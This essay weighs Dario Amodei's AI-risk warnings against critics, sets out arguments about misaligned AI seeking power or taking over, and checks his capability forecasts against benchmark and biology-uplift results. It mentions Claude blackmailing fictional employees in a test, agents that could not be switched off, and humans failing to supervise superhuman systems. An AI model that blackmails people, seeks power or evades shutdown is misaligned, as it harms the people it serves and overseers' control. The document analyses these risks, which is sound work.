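If preparation is worth four times the harm of a false alarm, a 20 percent chance of danger is enough to justify a warning. If the two are equal, the chance must be at least 50 percent. Huang talks almost entirely about the harm of false alarms and Amodei almost entirely about the value of preparation, so they can disagree about whether to warn people even if they agree on how likely the danger is.

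In June 2026, Amodei answered the complaint about frightening people. He completely rejected the view, held by some in the industry, that AI had an image problem and needed "better marketing". He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real, not because AI executives have been "insufficiently Panglossian". He said he had a duty to be open about the risks, and he described public concern as democratic accountability working as it should, as long as it leads to solutions rather than anger and violence.

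Clark had made a related point in his 2025 speech, arguing that AI companies should spend less time persuading the public of particular dangers and more time listening to unions, social groups and religious leaders. He thought this because people were already having dreams like one a relative of his had. The relative, a schoolteacher, was stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming at it.

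The appeal to duty is a good reply to anyone who wants the leaders to keep quiet about dangers they believe in. But it depends on the public's fears being correct, which Huang and LeCun deny. A duty of candour also covers the odds, which Amodei's January essay left out.

### What a motive proves

Anthropic gains if people believe its forecasts. That is a reason to give its word less weight and to check the evidence, but it doesn't make the forecasts false.

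Bayes' rule gives the size of the discount. Let $T$ mean that a danger is real, $F$ that it isn't, and $W$ that the company warns about it. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid W)}{P(F \mid W)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(F)} \times \frac{P(W \mid T)}{P(W \mid F)}$$

The last fraction compares the probability of the warning if the danger is real with its probability if the danger isn't real. A listener might start with a 20 percent belief in the danger. If a disinterested expert would give the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real and 10 percent when it isn't, the warning should raise that belief to about 69 percent. If a company with something to sell would also give the warning 90 percent of the time when the danger is real, but 60 percent when it isn't, the belief should rise only to about 27 percent. A strong motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but it never lowers the belief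 below its starting point.

The critics' claims deserve the same discount for self-interest. Huang sells chips, Altman runs Anthropic's closest rival, Sacks is an investor and LeCun has long promoted a competing kind of AI. Their reassurances would serve their interests whether or not they were true, so the forecasts have to be judged on the evidence about the models.

Anthropic's motive also isn't as simple as critics suggest, because its warnings have lost it political favour. Jones (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC* that Amodei was in Washington two months after Sacks's attack, trying to repair strained relations with the White House. Amodei also says that Anthropic gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. But there is little sign that the warnings lost it customers elsewhere. Its revenue grew sevenfold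 over nine months that included the "white-collar bloodbath" interview. That doesn't prove the warning helped, but it clearly didn't ruin the business.

### Telling sincerity from interest

Hype and fear-mongering call for different behavior from a company, though critics often use the words as if they meant the same thing. A company hyping a product wants customers to think it is powerful and safe, while one spreading fear to get rules passed wants politicians to think it is dangerous. Altman's bomb shelter comparison combines the two, but the combination works mainly in security, where a company can sell both the threat and the protection against it. It is hard to see how reporting that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees in a test would help Anthropic sell it to a bank.

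| Conduct | If the aim is sales | If the aim is to burden rivals | If the leaders mean it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a risky model | Quickly and widely | Quickly, while asking for limits on others | Late or to few customers, even if rivals don't wait |
| Rules they support | Very few | Costly ones that Anthropic already meets | Ones that would also stop Anthropic |
| Reporting their own models' faults | Rarely | Often, when a law is under debate | Routinely, including when it helps nobody's campaign |
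| A forecast fails | A new date, with the same confidence | Attention moves to another danger | Lower odds, stated publicly |

Supporting SB 53 fits the last two columns about equally well, since the law placed little burden on Anthropic. A proposal that would let the government block Anthropic's own models fits the last column better. The best test would be how the company behaves the first time such a rule delays a product it badly wants to sell. Judging whether it already accepts such burdens requires looking at its record, and a few gestures that demanded little of it wouldn't be enough.

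Private statements are useful evidence because someone who exaggerates danger for effect should sound calmer in private than in public. Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, reported that AI executives sound more alarmed in private, and Amodei's 2017 letter to OpenAI's executives is similar evidence. Clark also recalls phone calls over the years in which he told Amodei he was worried that Amodei kept being right, but this is weaker evidence because he told the story in a speech. Internal emails released in a lawsuit would be much better evidence than any of these. A share prospectus would be worse, because lawyers list every conceivable risk to protect the company from shareholder lawsuits.

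None of that evidence could rule out LeCun's other explanation, that Amodei is sincere but deluded. Only results can do that, so it matters how the leaders react if their forecasts fail. Clark has already said what he would conclude if AI can't train its own successor by the end of 2028. If he moves the date to 2031 instead of drawing that conclusion, his critics will have a much stronger case than they have now.

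## The case that the warnings are too mild

Some critics think Amodei's warnings are too mild, unlike Huang and LeCun, who think he frightens people for no good reason. Most of these critics work on AI safety or write about it. They accept that powerful AI may come soon, but expect it to be much harder to control than Amodei suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the essay was good in many ways, but that Amodei was at his weakest when criticising people more worried than he is.

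### "Doomerism"

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to Amodei's attack on "doomerism" because he thinks people can reach a very high estimate of the risk by ordinary reasoning. He puts the chance that misaligned AI takes over at about 40 percent. He agrees that some people who give high estimates are sensationalist, but says the same is true of some who think the risk is low, and that Amodei wouldn't want to be judged by them.

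Mowshowitz calls the word a slur. He finds it ironic that the head of a company called Anthropic opens an essay with a film about aliens and then complains that other people sound like religion or science fiction. He argues that any plain account of what very powerful machines might do will sound like science fiction.

Amodei does write that many people have thought soberly about these risks for years, but he doesn't name any of them. He then attributes the argument that AI will inevitably seek power to "many who adopt the doomerism I described above". Because he has just described doomerism as quasi-religious, readers will probably not give that argument much consideration.

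The critics also want Amodei to be blunter. Mowshowitz thinks "autonomy risks" is far too polite a name for AI killing everyone. Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about AI for more than two decades, discussed the essay's "missing mood" with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. Stewart's colleague Rob Bensinger, speaking for himself, complains that Amodei gave his 25 percent figure only because someone asked him on stage, and that few outsiders know what "really, really badly" means. Bensinger also quotes Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks have an "abstract and distant nature", a strange description from someone who expects powerful AI within years. This criticism fits Amodei's earlier statements better than the January essay, in which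 he writes about AI exterminating humanity, though he does so deep in the text, where a hurried reader could miss it.

### Does it matter how many goals an AI has?

The most technical dispute is about power-seeking. Amodei says the pessimists' argument contains a hidden assumption that a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI and the argument's best-known advocate, denies this. The pessimists' standard example is a superintelligent machine that wants only paperclips and turns the whole world into them, but he says they gave it one goal only because that is easier to explain. "The number of things It wants bears zero relevance to anything," he wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. By this argument, a machine that wanted both paperclips and staples would be just as dangerous.

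A small calculation shows why. Suppose a system controls resources $R$ and divides them among $n$ goals. It gets a value of $w_i \ln x_i$ from spending $x_i$ on goal $i$, so each extra unit spent on a goal is worth less than the one before. The division it likes best is

$$x_i = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}\, R$$

An AI system with one goal puts all its resources into that goal. With two equally weighted goals, each gets half, and with a hundred, each gets 1 percent. If none of the goals concerns people, people get nothing. If human welfare is one of the hundred, people get 1 percent, which would equal today's entire economy if AI had made the world a hundred times richer. But this even split depends on diminishing returns. If each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the system puts everything into whichever goal yields the most per unit, and people may get nothing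 even though it gives their welfare some weight.

Put in premises, the critics' argument is:

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will have goals and will choose actions that achieve them well.
2. Power helps with nearly any set of goals, large or small.
3. Unless the system cares about people, and cares enough, it has no reason to leave them any power or resources.
4. Developers don't know how to make a far more capable system care in this way.
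5. So such a system would probably take power, and people would lose control of the future or die.

These premises don't include the claim that the system has a single goal, so the critics are right that Amodei misstates their argument. But his theory of personas does bear on two of the premises. If models absorb humanlike motives, there is reason to doubt the fourth, since care for other people is a very common human motive. If training also teaches a model how to go about a task, there is reason to doubt the first, because a model that has learned to work honestly might pass up an effective plan that requires deceit.

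Yudkowsky replies that a random collection of a hundred goals would almost certainly not include wanting a world full of happy beings who care about each other, because that goal is so specific. Training on human text raises the odds, but he compares this to having monkeys at typewriters choose letters according to the patterns of English. They would be vastly more likely to produce Shakespeare than monkeys typing at random, but they still wouldn't produce it.

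In making this comparison, he assumes what he needs to prove. Language models have learned far more from human writing than the order of letters, and they can already give sensible moral advice. A better reply would be that understanding what people value is different from wanting it, since a good con man understands his victims very well. Amodei's evidence that Claude behaves like a character with a view of itself suggests that training gives a model something like motives as well as knowledge, but nobody yet knows how firmly it holds them.

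On the first premise, Mowshowitz expects the psychological complexity to disappear as systems improve. He thinks it is a way of coping with limitations, and that people who become very good at something also start to act closer to optimally. That's true of how experts work, but it doesn't seem to simplify what they want. A chess champion plays much better moves than an amateur and still wants friends, money and leisure. Mowshowitz also claims that an AI built to be virtuous or to follow rules would conclude that it should gain power. This is much weaker than his other points, since "don't seize power" is an easy rule to write down, though it is difficult to make a system keep it.

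The critics have a better reason to expect single-minded systems. Greenblatt thinks wildly superhuman systems would be very effective at pursuing long-range goals, and Amodei's own expectation that longer tasks will make models more coherent supports this. Greenblatt also thinks people couldn't supervise such systems properly, because they often wouldn't understand what the systems were doing, even after studying it. If he is right, the varied character Anthropic has found in Claude may not last, though researchers can't test this on today's models.

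Amodei is worried even without the theory of power-seeking. He holds what he calls a more moderate version of the pessimists' position, that models develop many strange behaviours, some of these will be coherent and persistent, and some of those will be destructive. He thinks that is enough for "existential danger", without any particular story of how it happens. Mowshowitz calls this an extremely modest and obvious claim. Both sides therefore think AI could destroy humanity, but they disagree about how likely it is. Greenblatt thinks takeover is very likely if developers build wildly superhuman systems with today's level of control.

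### Beyond the level of genius

In his thought experiment, Amodei asks what 50 million geniuses might do. Mowshowitz replies that they would obviously start building better AI, better robots and more efficient chips. He thinks how a stable country of geniuses would behave over several years is mostly the wrong question, because the world would already have passed the point of no return.

Amodei knows that powerful AI could build something stronger, and treats this as a danger elsewhere. But his confidence in Anthropic's methods comes from models that people can still mostly understand. Greenblatt points out that if AI automates research, many years of progress could happen in one, perhaps with quite different kinds of systems. What Anthropic has learned from Claude might then be of little use for those systems. Greenblatt says the companies that take this problem seriously mainly hope that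 AI will also do the safety research, and do it quickly enough. He thinks this could work but could also fail in several ways.

Amodei explained why he doubted such a leap in an interview with Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist. He doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at many problems than 100 million geniuses, because somebody still has to run the experiments and comply with the law. Participants in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a debate on the forum LessWrong, quote the interview at length. Several reject the debate's title, arguing that a country of geniuses already meets the usual definition of superintelligence. They think he believes in it but expects it to change the world more slowly than they expect.

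Amodei's argument works much better for benefits than for dangers. A new drug has to go through trials, but a system that breaks into computers doesn't need a regulator's approval. He comes close to admitting this in the same interview, where he says an AI that "didn't have to care about us humans" might go to Mars and build a society of automated factories. He also says progress has a maximum speed if people want it to happen in "a human and humane way", but an AI that had turned against people wouldn't share that wish.

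### Dissent inside Anthropic

Greenblatt also wished that Amodei had answered the people on Anthropic's alignment team who think the risk is much higher than he implies. Some of Anthropic's staff made their disagreement public that autumn. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* that Coxon told the television programme Meet the Press that AI researchers were building a superhuman mind without understanding what it wants or how it thinks, and compared its arrival to that of aliens. He expected AI's abilities to be "quite scary" within six months to a year, and worried that people couldn't switch off a swarm of agents that had spread across the internet.

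Coxon's interview came a day after Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he gave nearly the same time frame and also cited the Hugging Face attack. They seemed to disagree less about the danger than about whether the companies were behaving responsibly. Hubinger agreed with Coxon that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI believe AI could wipe out humanity. Their belief makes it harder to dismiss the pessimists as people who have never built AI systems, but it isn't independent confirmation, because Anthropic attracts people already worried about AI.

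In an interview that the nonprofit Palisade Research published on 15 November, Tao Lin, who works on blocking harmful uses of Claude, forecast "broadly superhuman" AI in about 1.3 years, around the end of 2027. Free Press Journal reports that he meant systems at least as good as the best human experts in almost every field, including filmmaking and politics. He said this was his personal view, not Anthropic's.

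Lin's forecast for jobs goes much further than Amodei's warning about entry-level office work. He expects nearly everyone to lose their current job and move to another, then become permanently unemployable and rely on the state. He said this would take time, since companies would first have to build billions of robots. He put the chance that people lose control to AI at around 20 percent, but didn't think extinction was particularly likely. He thought people might live on contentedly without running anything, as in the film *WALL-E*.

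He wants AI companies to cut the pace of research to about a quarter of today's. If all of them did so, and progress slowed in proportion, the remaining 1.3 years of work would take 5.2 years, and broadly superhuman AI would arrive in early 2032. That delay of almost four years is far longer than the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026) stresses that Lin's warning appeared days before Anthropic's shares began trading, and that employees' pay includes equity. But calling for such a slowdown would be an odd way to promote the shares, since investors were hardly counting on one.

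### More worry doesn't mean earlier dates

The people most afraid of AI are not necessarily those who expect it soonest. Mowshowitz gives powerful AI less than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but he thinks the world is on a path "likely to kill literally everyone". Greenblatt rejects Amodei's claim that, if the trend continues, AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years. By his own simple extrapolation of time horizons, it would be about five years before models could complete year-long software tasks with 80 percent reliability, and progress outside software is slower.

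| Person | Arrival of powerful AI | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | About 50% within one to three years of February 2026 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" |
| Greenblatt | About 25% within three years of January 2026, 50% within eight | About 40% for a takeover by misaligned AI |
| Mowshowitz | Under 10% by the end of 2027 | No figure, but "likely" to kill everyone |
| Lin | Around the end of 2027, for "broadly superhuman" AI | About 20% that people lose control |

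The percentages in the last column are for different outcomes, so they don't rank the four exactly. Still, Greenblatt expects powerful AI later than Lin does and gives a higher chance of losing control to it. The date depends mostly on how fast AI improves, while the danger depends on whether anyone can control it once it arrives. Persuading Greenblatt to add five years to his forecast might reduce his fear a little, because safety researchers would have more time, but it wouldn't answer his reasons for it.

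### Small remedies for large stakes

In January Amodei asked mainly for transparency laws and export controls. Mowshowitz agrees with both and calls transparency a fine place to start, but he asks what should come next. He was struck that the responsible voice in the industry described a danger to all of humanity yet saw a path only to a "slight moderation" of AI development.

Stewart accuses Anthropic of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 the company wrote that it should always act as if AI might be very hard to make safe, until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In the January essay Amodei says that much stronger action requires stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger". The contrast is weaker than Stewart suggests, since the earlier statement was about how Anthropic should behave and the later one was mostly about what governments should impose. But the burden of proof still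 matters, because if evidence of danger tends to appear late, a rule that waits for it will also come late.

The critics also doubt the plan to gain time by denying China chips and then use the lead to work on safety. Greenblatt estimates that even if Anthropic were leading by three months, the chance of an AI takeover would be around 20 percent. He thinks a lead of two or three years, used well, would make AI substantially safer, but he doesn't expect anyone to have one. Rivals could also steal the models, because the companies' security is too weak to stop the most capable spies. And a lead in computing power may gain little time when it matters most. If automated research were running at ten times today's pace and a company cut its computing power to a fifth, research might still run at twice today's pace.

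Greenblatt would have the US government seek a deal with China instead. He thinks the two countries could verify a slowdown, though it would be harder than verifying the easiest arms control treaties. He also thinks some versions would be simple to enforce, such as each side destroying much of its computing power. Amodei wrote in January that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Bensinger points out that Amodei calls the belief in inevitable doom self-fulfilling, and says the belief that coordination with China is hopeless is a much better example of a self-fulfilling belief.

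Amodei's defence is mainly political. He fears that another overreach would bring another backlash, and many of the companies that a law would bind don't believe in the danger at all. Rules written too early can also be bad. He says Anthropic repeatedly found that limits in its own Responsible Scaling Policy that had seemed important in advance turned out to be silly. If legislators required tests that waste time without improving safety, they would produce what he calls "safety theater" and discredit the cause. So he would start with disclosure and base the strength of later rules on the evidence.

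Mowshowitz blames the backlash mostly on a coordinated campaign by powerful economic interests, and on people relaxing as time passed without a disaster. He concedes that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a mistake and that some proposed laws would have covered models that were too small. These concessions give Amodei's account some support. Greenblatt more usefully objects that Amodei should distinguish what a reasonable government would do if it knew what he knows from what he thinks governments can be persuaded to do. Greenblatt guesses that Amodei would support very strong action if the political will existed. If so, the January essay described what Amodei thought was achievable, and readers could easily mistake that for what he thought was enough.

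Amodei's September call for a slowdown shows that his approach lets him respond to evidence. But the Hugging Face attack, which helped prompt the call, left people time to react. The critics fear that the first convincing evidence will be a disaster from which nobody can recover, in which case waiting for evidence would not help.

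## Have the capability forecasts come true so far?

Amodei has been making forecasts with dates since 2023, and several of those dates have passed, though his critics, whether they find him alarmist or complacent, argue mostly about systems that don't exist yet.

| Subject and date | Wording | Latest deadline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, July 2023 | "a substantial risk" that AI fills in "all the missing pieces", without safeguards | July 2026 | Laboratory trial with beginners | Little sign of it in mid-2025 |
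| Science, July 2023 | AI "may facilitate extraordinary insights" in many fields | July 2026 | None agreed | Partly true, mainly in mathematics |
| Conversation, August 2023 | Like talking to a "well educated human" for an hour | August 2026 | Patel's judgement | True |
| Code, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | Share of merged lines | False, even at Anthropic |
| Code, March 2025 | AI "may be" writing "essentially all of the code" | March 2026 | Share of merged lines | False overall, true for some engineers |
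| Powerful AI, as Patel quoted Anthropic | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Amodei's definition | Unmet, with a few months left |

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025 Mike Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked Amodei how AI would affect jobs. According to the council's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in three to six months, and that after a year "we may be in a world" where it wrote nearly all of it. Programmers, he said, would still have to decide what an app should do and whether its design was secure.

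He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the forecast as something "we are finding", which suggests Anthropic's own experience, but he was answering a question about employment in general. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all the code anyone produced, and the caption under his photograph left out his "may". Looking back on the forecast in January 2026, Fortune gave its deadline as six to nine months.

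If he meant all code, he was wrong by a wide margin. After the six months had passed, The Information asked Claude to grade the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Using industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20–25 percent of the code that went into production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but Fortune later gave a similar range for most businesses, 20 to 40 percent. Google, which has better tools than most companies, has said that AI generates 75 percent of its code.

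The forecast was more accurate if Amodei meant Anthropic. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. Soon afterwards he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams but "not uniformly".

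In Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that Claude wrote about half of the lines that engineers had merged, meaning added to a shared body of code that colleagues use or the company deploys. He also estimated that only a minority of teams reached 90 percent. Counting all useful code, including scripts that someone runs once and throws away, would bring Claude's share closer to 90 percent. He relied partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

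Greenblatt also estimated how wrong the forecast was. He took "three to six months" to mean roughly a 65 percent chance within six months, and expected the real figure to be 9 to 15 months. He reckoned he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit, a modest margin, meaning that he gave the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability Amodei did. It bothered him more that Amodei had called the forecast true and never clearly corrected himself, and he concluded that people shouldn't put much trust in Amodei's offhand remarks.

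Anthropic's official figure, published in June 2026, was that Claude had authored more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. Anthropic considers this conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that other software generates. Its other numbers support this. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. If people wrote a fifth of those lines, engineers would be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe because some of them say they have stopped writing any. So Claude's share had probably passed 90 percent by then, about eight months after the deadline.

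The twelve-month forecast said only that AI "may be" writing essentially all code, so it can't strictly fail. AI was writing all the code for some engineers within that time. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said he hadn't written any code for more than two months (Nolan 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). Because he leads such a product, he is hardly typical of programmers, even at Anthropic.

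### What the share of code leaves out

In February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei said his forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code had come true "at least at some places". But he called this test "a very weak criterion" and said people had wrongly taken the forecast to mean that companies would need 90 percent fewer engineers. He described harder tests, in which AI would write all the code, then do 90 percent of an engineer's whole job, including testing features and writing memos, and then do all of it. Even then, he said, engineers might find new work managing the models, though he expects demand for engineers to fall by 90 percent eventually.

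Patel pointed out that compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions a chip can run, already write all the instructions that computers execute. Nobody takes this to mean that compilers have replaced programmers.

Suppose people write as many lines as before, AI writes a share $f$ of the total, and each AI line is worth a fraction $v$ of a human line. Output then grows by the factor

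$$1 + v\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

With $f$ at 90 percent, output is ten times as large if AI lines are as valuable as human ones, but only 1.9 times as large if they are worth a tenth as much. $v$ is probably well below 1, because AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for a lot they would never have bothered to write, such as extra tests or a nicer page for viewing results. Greenblatt guessed that even 90 percent would make engineers less than twice as productive. A reader objected that the code merged at Anthropic would have to be much worse than before for the gain to be that small, but good code can still add little value. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in lines almost certainly overstates the real gain.

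### The forecasts of 2023

In an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that in two or three years someone might talk to a model for an hour and find it "basically like a generally well educated human". He thought the main thing that could prevent this was a slowdown for safety reasons. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, has since agreed that the forecast came true, though without the office automation he had expected.

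Amodei had warned in 2023 that a model could pass the conversation test before it became dangerous, took over AI research or changed the economy. He reasoned that businesses would need time to fit chatbots into their work, and that a model that beats the average person at everything might still add little to a team of top experts. This was one of his better forecasts. But he also suspected that all of these thresholds would "come within a few years", and more than three years later AI has not passed them all.

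His forecast about biological weapons was more specific. In July 2023 Amodei told a Senate subcommittee, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), that some steps in making such a weapon require expertise that nobody can get from Google or a textbook. On the podcast he gave the example of knowing what went wrong when a laboratory procedure fails. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts and found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". If the trend continued for two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them, unless developers put safeguards in place. Asked about his confidence, he said "It could be 50-50."

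Developers did add safeguards, so ordinary use of their models can't test the claim. In the summer of 2025, a team led by the research organisation Active Site tested models without those protections. The study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and nobody told them which methods or materials to use. Half could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

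AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without, a gap that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it deserves less weight.

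The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the low success rates it produced. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of people to succeed without AI and 40.4 percent with it, and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Both expected AI to more than double the success rate. With so few successes in either group, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so its finding of no significant difference doesn't show that AI made no difference. The range from 0.74 to 2.62 is more informative because it allows for a doubling but probably not a tripling. In mid-2025, Anthropic's own measurements had suggested a doubling or tripling in several relevant areas.

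The details fit Amodei's account of what was missing. In 2023 he said that models' habit of inventing facts was "the thing that's keeping us safe", and the models in the trial often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because video shows how to handle cells better than text does. The group with AI also lost confidence in it over the weeks.

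So the models of that summer could not fill in all the missing pieces for beginners. But the trial ended in August 2025, just after the start of the period Amodei had given, and researchers seem not to have published a comparable one with the models of 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, since someone with more skill at using AI, or better tools built around it, might do much better. The tasks were also easier than a real project, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. (One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs. It advised on the design but didn't control it.)

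### Powerful AI, one property at a time

Amodei defines powerful AI by a list of properties, so readers can check how many of them AI systems had in late 2026.

AI has come closest in mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5 percent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version, and Epoch declared that the tier could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models. AI that rivals the best mathematicians therefore looks plausible. But Amodei's definition covers most relevant fields, including biology and writing, where the evidence is much thinner. The ART discovery is preliminary, and no test can show that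 a novel is extremely good.

The next property is skill at everything a person does through a computer. ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this with small game-like worlds without instructions, where the player has to discover the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reported that the best model at the launch in March scored 0.50 percent. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 percent with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. Amodei's definition allows for a system of several parts, so the higher score is arguably the fairer one. But even that score only matches ordinary people, and his definition requires AI to beat the most capable.

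Powerful AI must also work alone for hours, days or weeks. METR's time horizons are the best measure of this, at least for software. By Anthropic's summary, its models could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024 and tasks of 12 hours two years later, each with a 50 percent success rate. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks can't give reliable results beyond that length. So AI meets the requirement for hours and may meet it for days, but nobody can yet measure whether it does for weeks. A 50 percent success rate is also far below what people expect of "a smart employee", Amodei's comparison.

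Long tasks require judgement as well as sustained work. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with an OpenAI model produced a similar outcome. Two cases are a very small sample, and the original authors may have been hard to please. Still, the task is close to the work that a "country of geniuses" would have to do well.

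There is less public evidence about speed and the number of copies. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude found the cause of a fault in about two hours, work that would normally take two to three days. Assuming eight-hour days, that is 8 to 12 times human speed, around the bottom of Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times. Nobody has shown millions of copies working at once, which he linked to the computing clusters of about 2027.

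| Property | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields | Nearly perfect on the hardest FrontierMath problems | Met or nearly met in mathematics, unproven in most fields |
| Better than the best people at anything done on a computer | Matches ordinary people on ARC-AGI-3 with special tools | Partly met |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | At least 16 hours, at 50 percent success | Met for hours, unproven for weeks |
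| Controls robots and laboratory equipment | Plans experiments that people carry out | Partly met |
| Millions of copies, 10–100 times human speed | About 10 times in one reported case | Partly met |
| Copies work together | About 950 agents in the search that found ART | Met for hundreds of copies |

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that AI couldn't yet build its successors unaided. A country of geniuses should be able to do that, so the essay implies that one didn't exist yet. His 2024 statement that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" hasn't been proved wrong, but statements about what "could" happen rarely are. For Anthropic's prediction to come true by early 2027, AI would have to close several large gaps within a few months.

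### What other forecasters expect

Outside forecasters mostly expect AI of this kind later than Amodei does, but they define it differently. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). It defined AGI as a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100.

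The panel's median chance of that was 80 percent. Half of that is 40 percent, so the typical expert gives AGI roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050. Amodei gave his country of geniuses a 90 percent chance within ten years. The institute's test is easier than his in one way, because nine out of ten professionals is a lower bar than the best person alive. But it covers every occupation, so one job that is hard to automate could delay the date by decades. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

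Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has forecasts for two kinds of AI. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, meaning one system that can pass a conversation test, do well on school mathematics and reading puzzles, and explore an old video game. They expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Its requirements include passing a much harder conversation test and directing a robot to assemble a model car. Amodei's definition of powerful AI doesn't include physical assembly, but it does require Nobel-level ability, which neither test does. The Metaculus dates look cautious beside his, since its users expect less capable systems to arrive later than he expects powerful AI.

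Greenblatt's median for the full automation of research engineering at the leading AI company was the start of 2032, though he thought it could plausibly happen before 2029. The AI Futures Project is closer to Anthropic on the underlying trend. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, while Anthropic says roughly every four. Amodei's view of recent progress isn't unusual, but he is more confident than most outsiders in extending the trend to fields where nobody has a comparable measure.

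### Results by the end of 2027 that would count against him

If powerful AI doesn't exist by the end of 2027, Anthropic's prediction of late 2026 or early 2027 will have been wrong. Amodei's own forecast would be less clearly wrong. In February 2026 he gave about a 50 percent chance of getting there within one to three years. If that chance is spread evenly over the three years, he gave about a 31 percent chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027 and a 69 percent chance that it wouldn't. Someone who had given it only a 5 percent chance by then would have put 95 percent on it not arriving, so the evidence would favor their forecast over his by less than 1.4 to 1.

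At the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025, Dario Amodei said with 70 or 80 percent confidence that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields, and do any remote work, in "another two years, three years, maybe four years". That puts the latest date at March 2029. Eleven months later he gave about 50 percent for almost the same date. He may have become less sure, or he may give a different number each time someone asks. Lowering the odds would be reasonable if progress had disappointed him, but he hasn't said that he was doing so.

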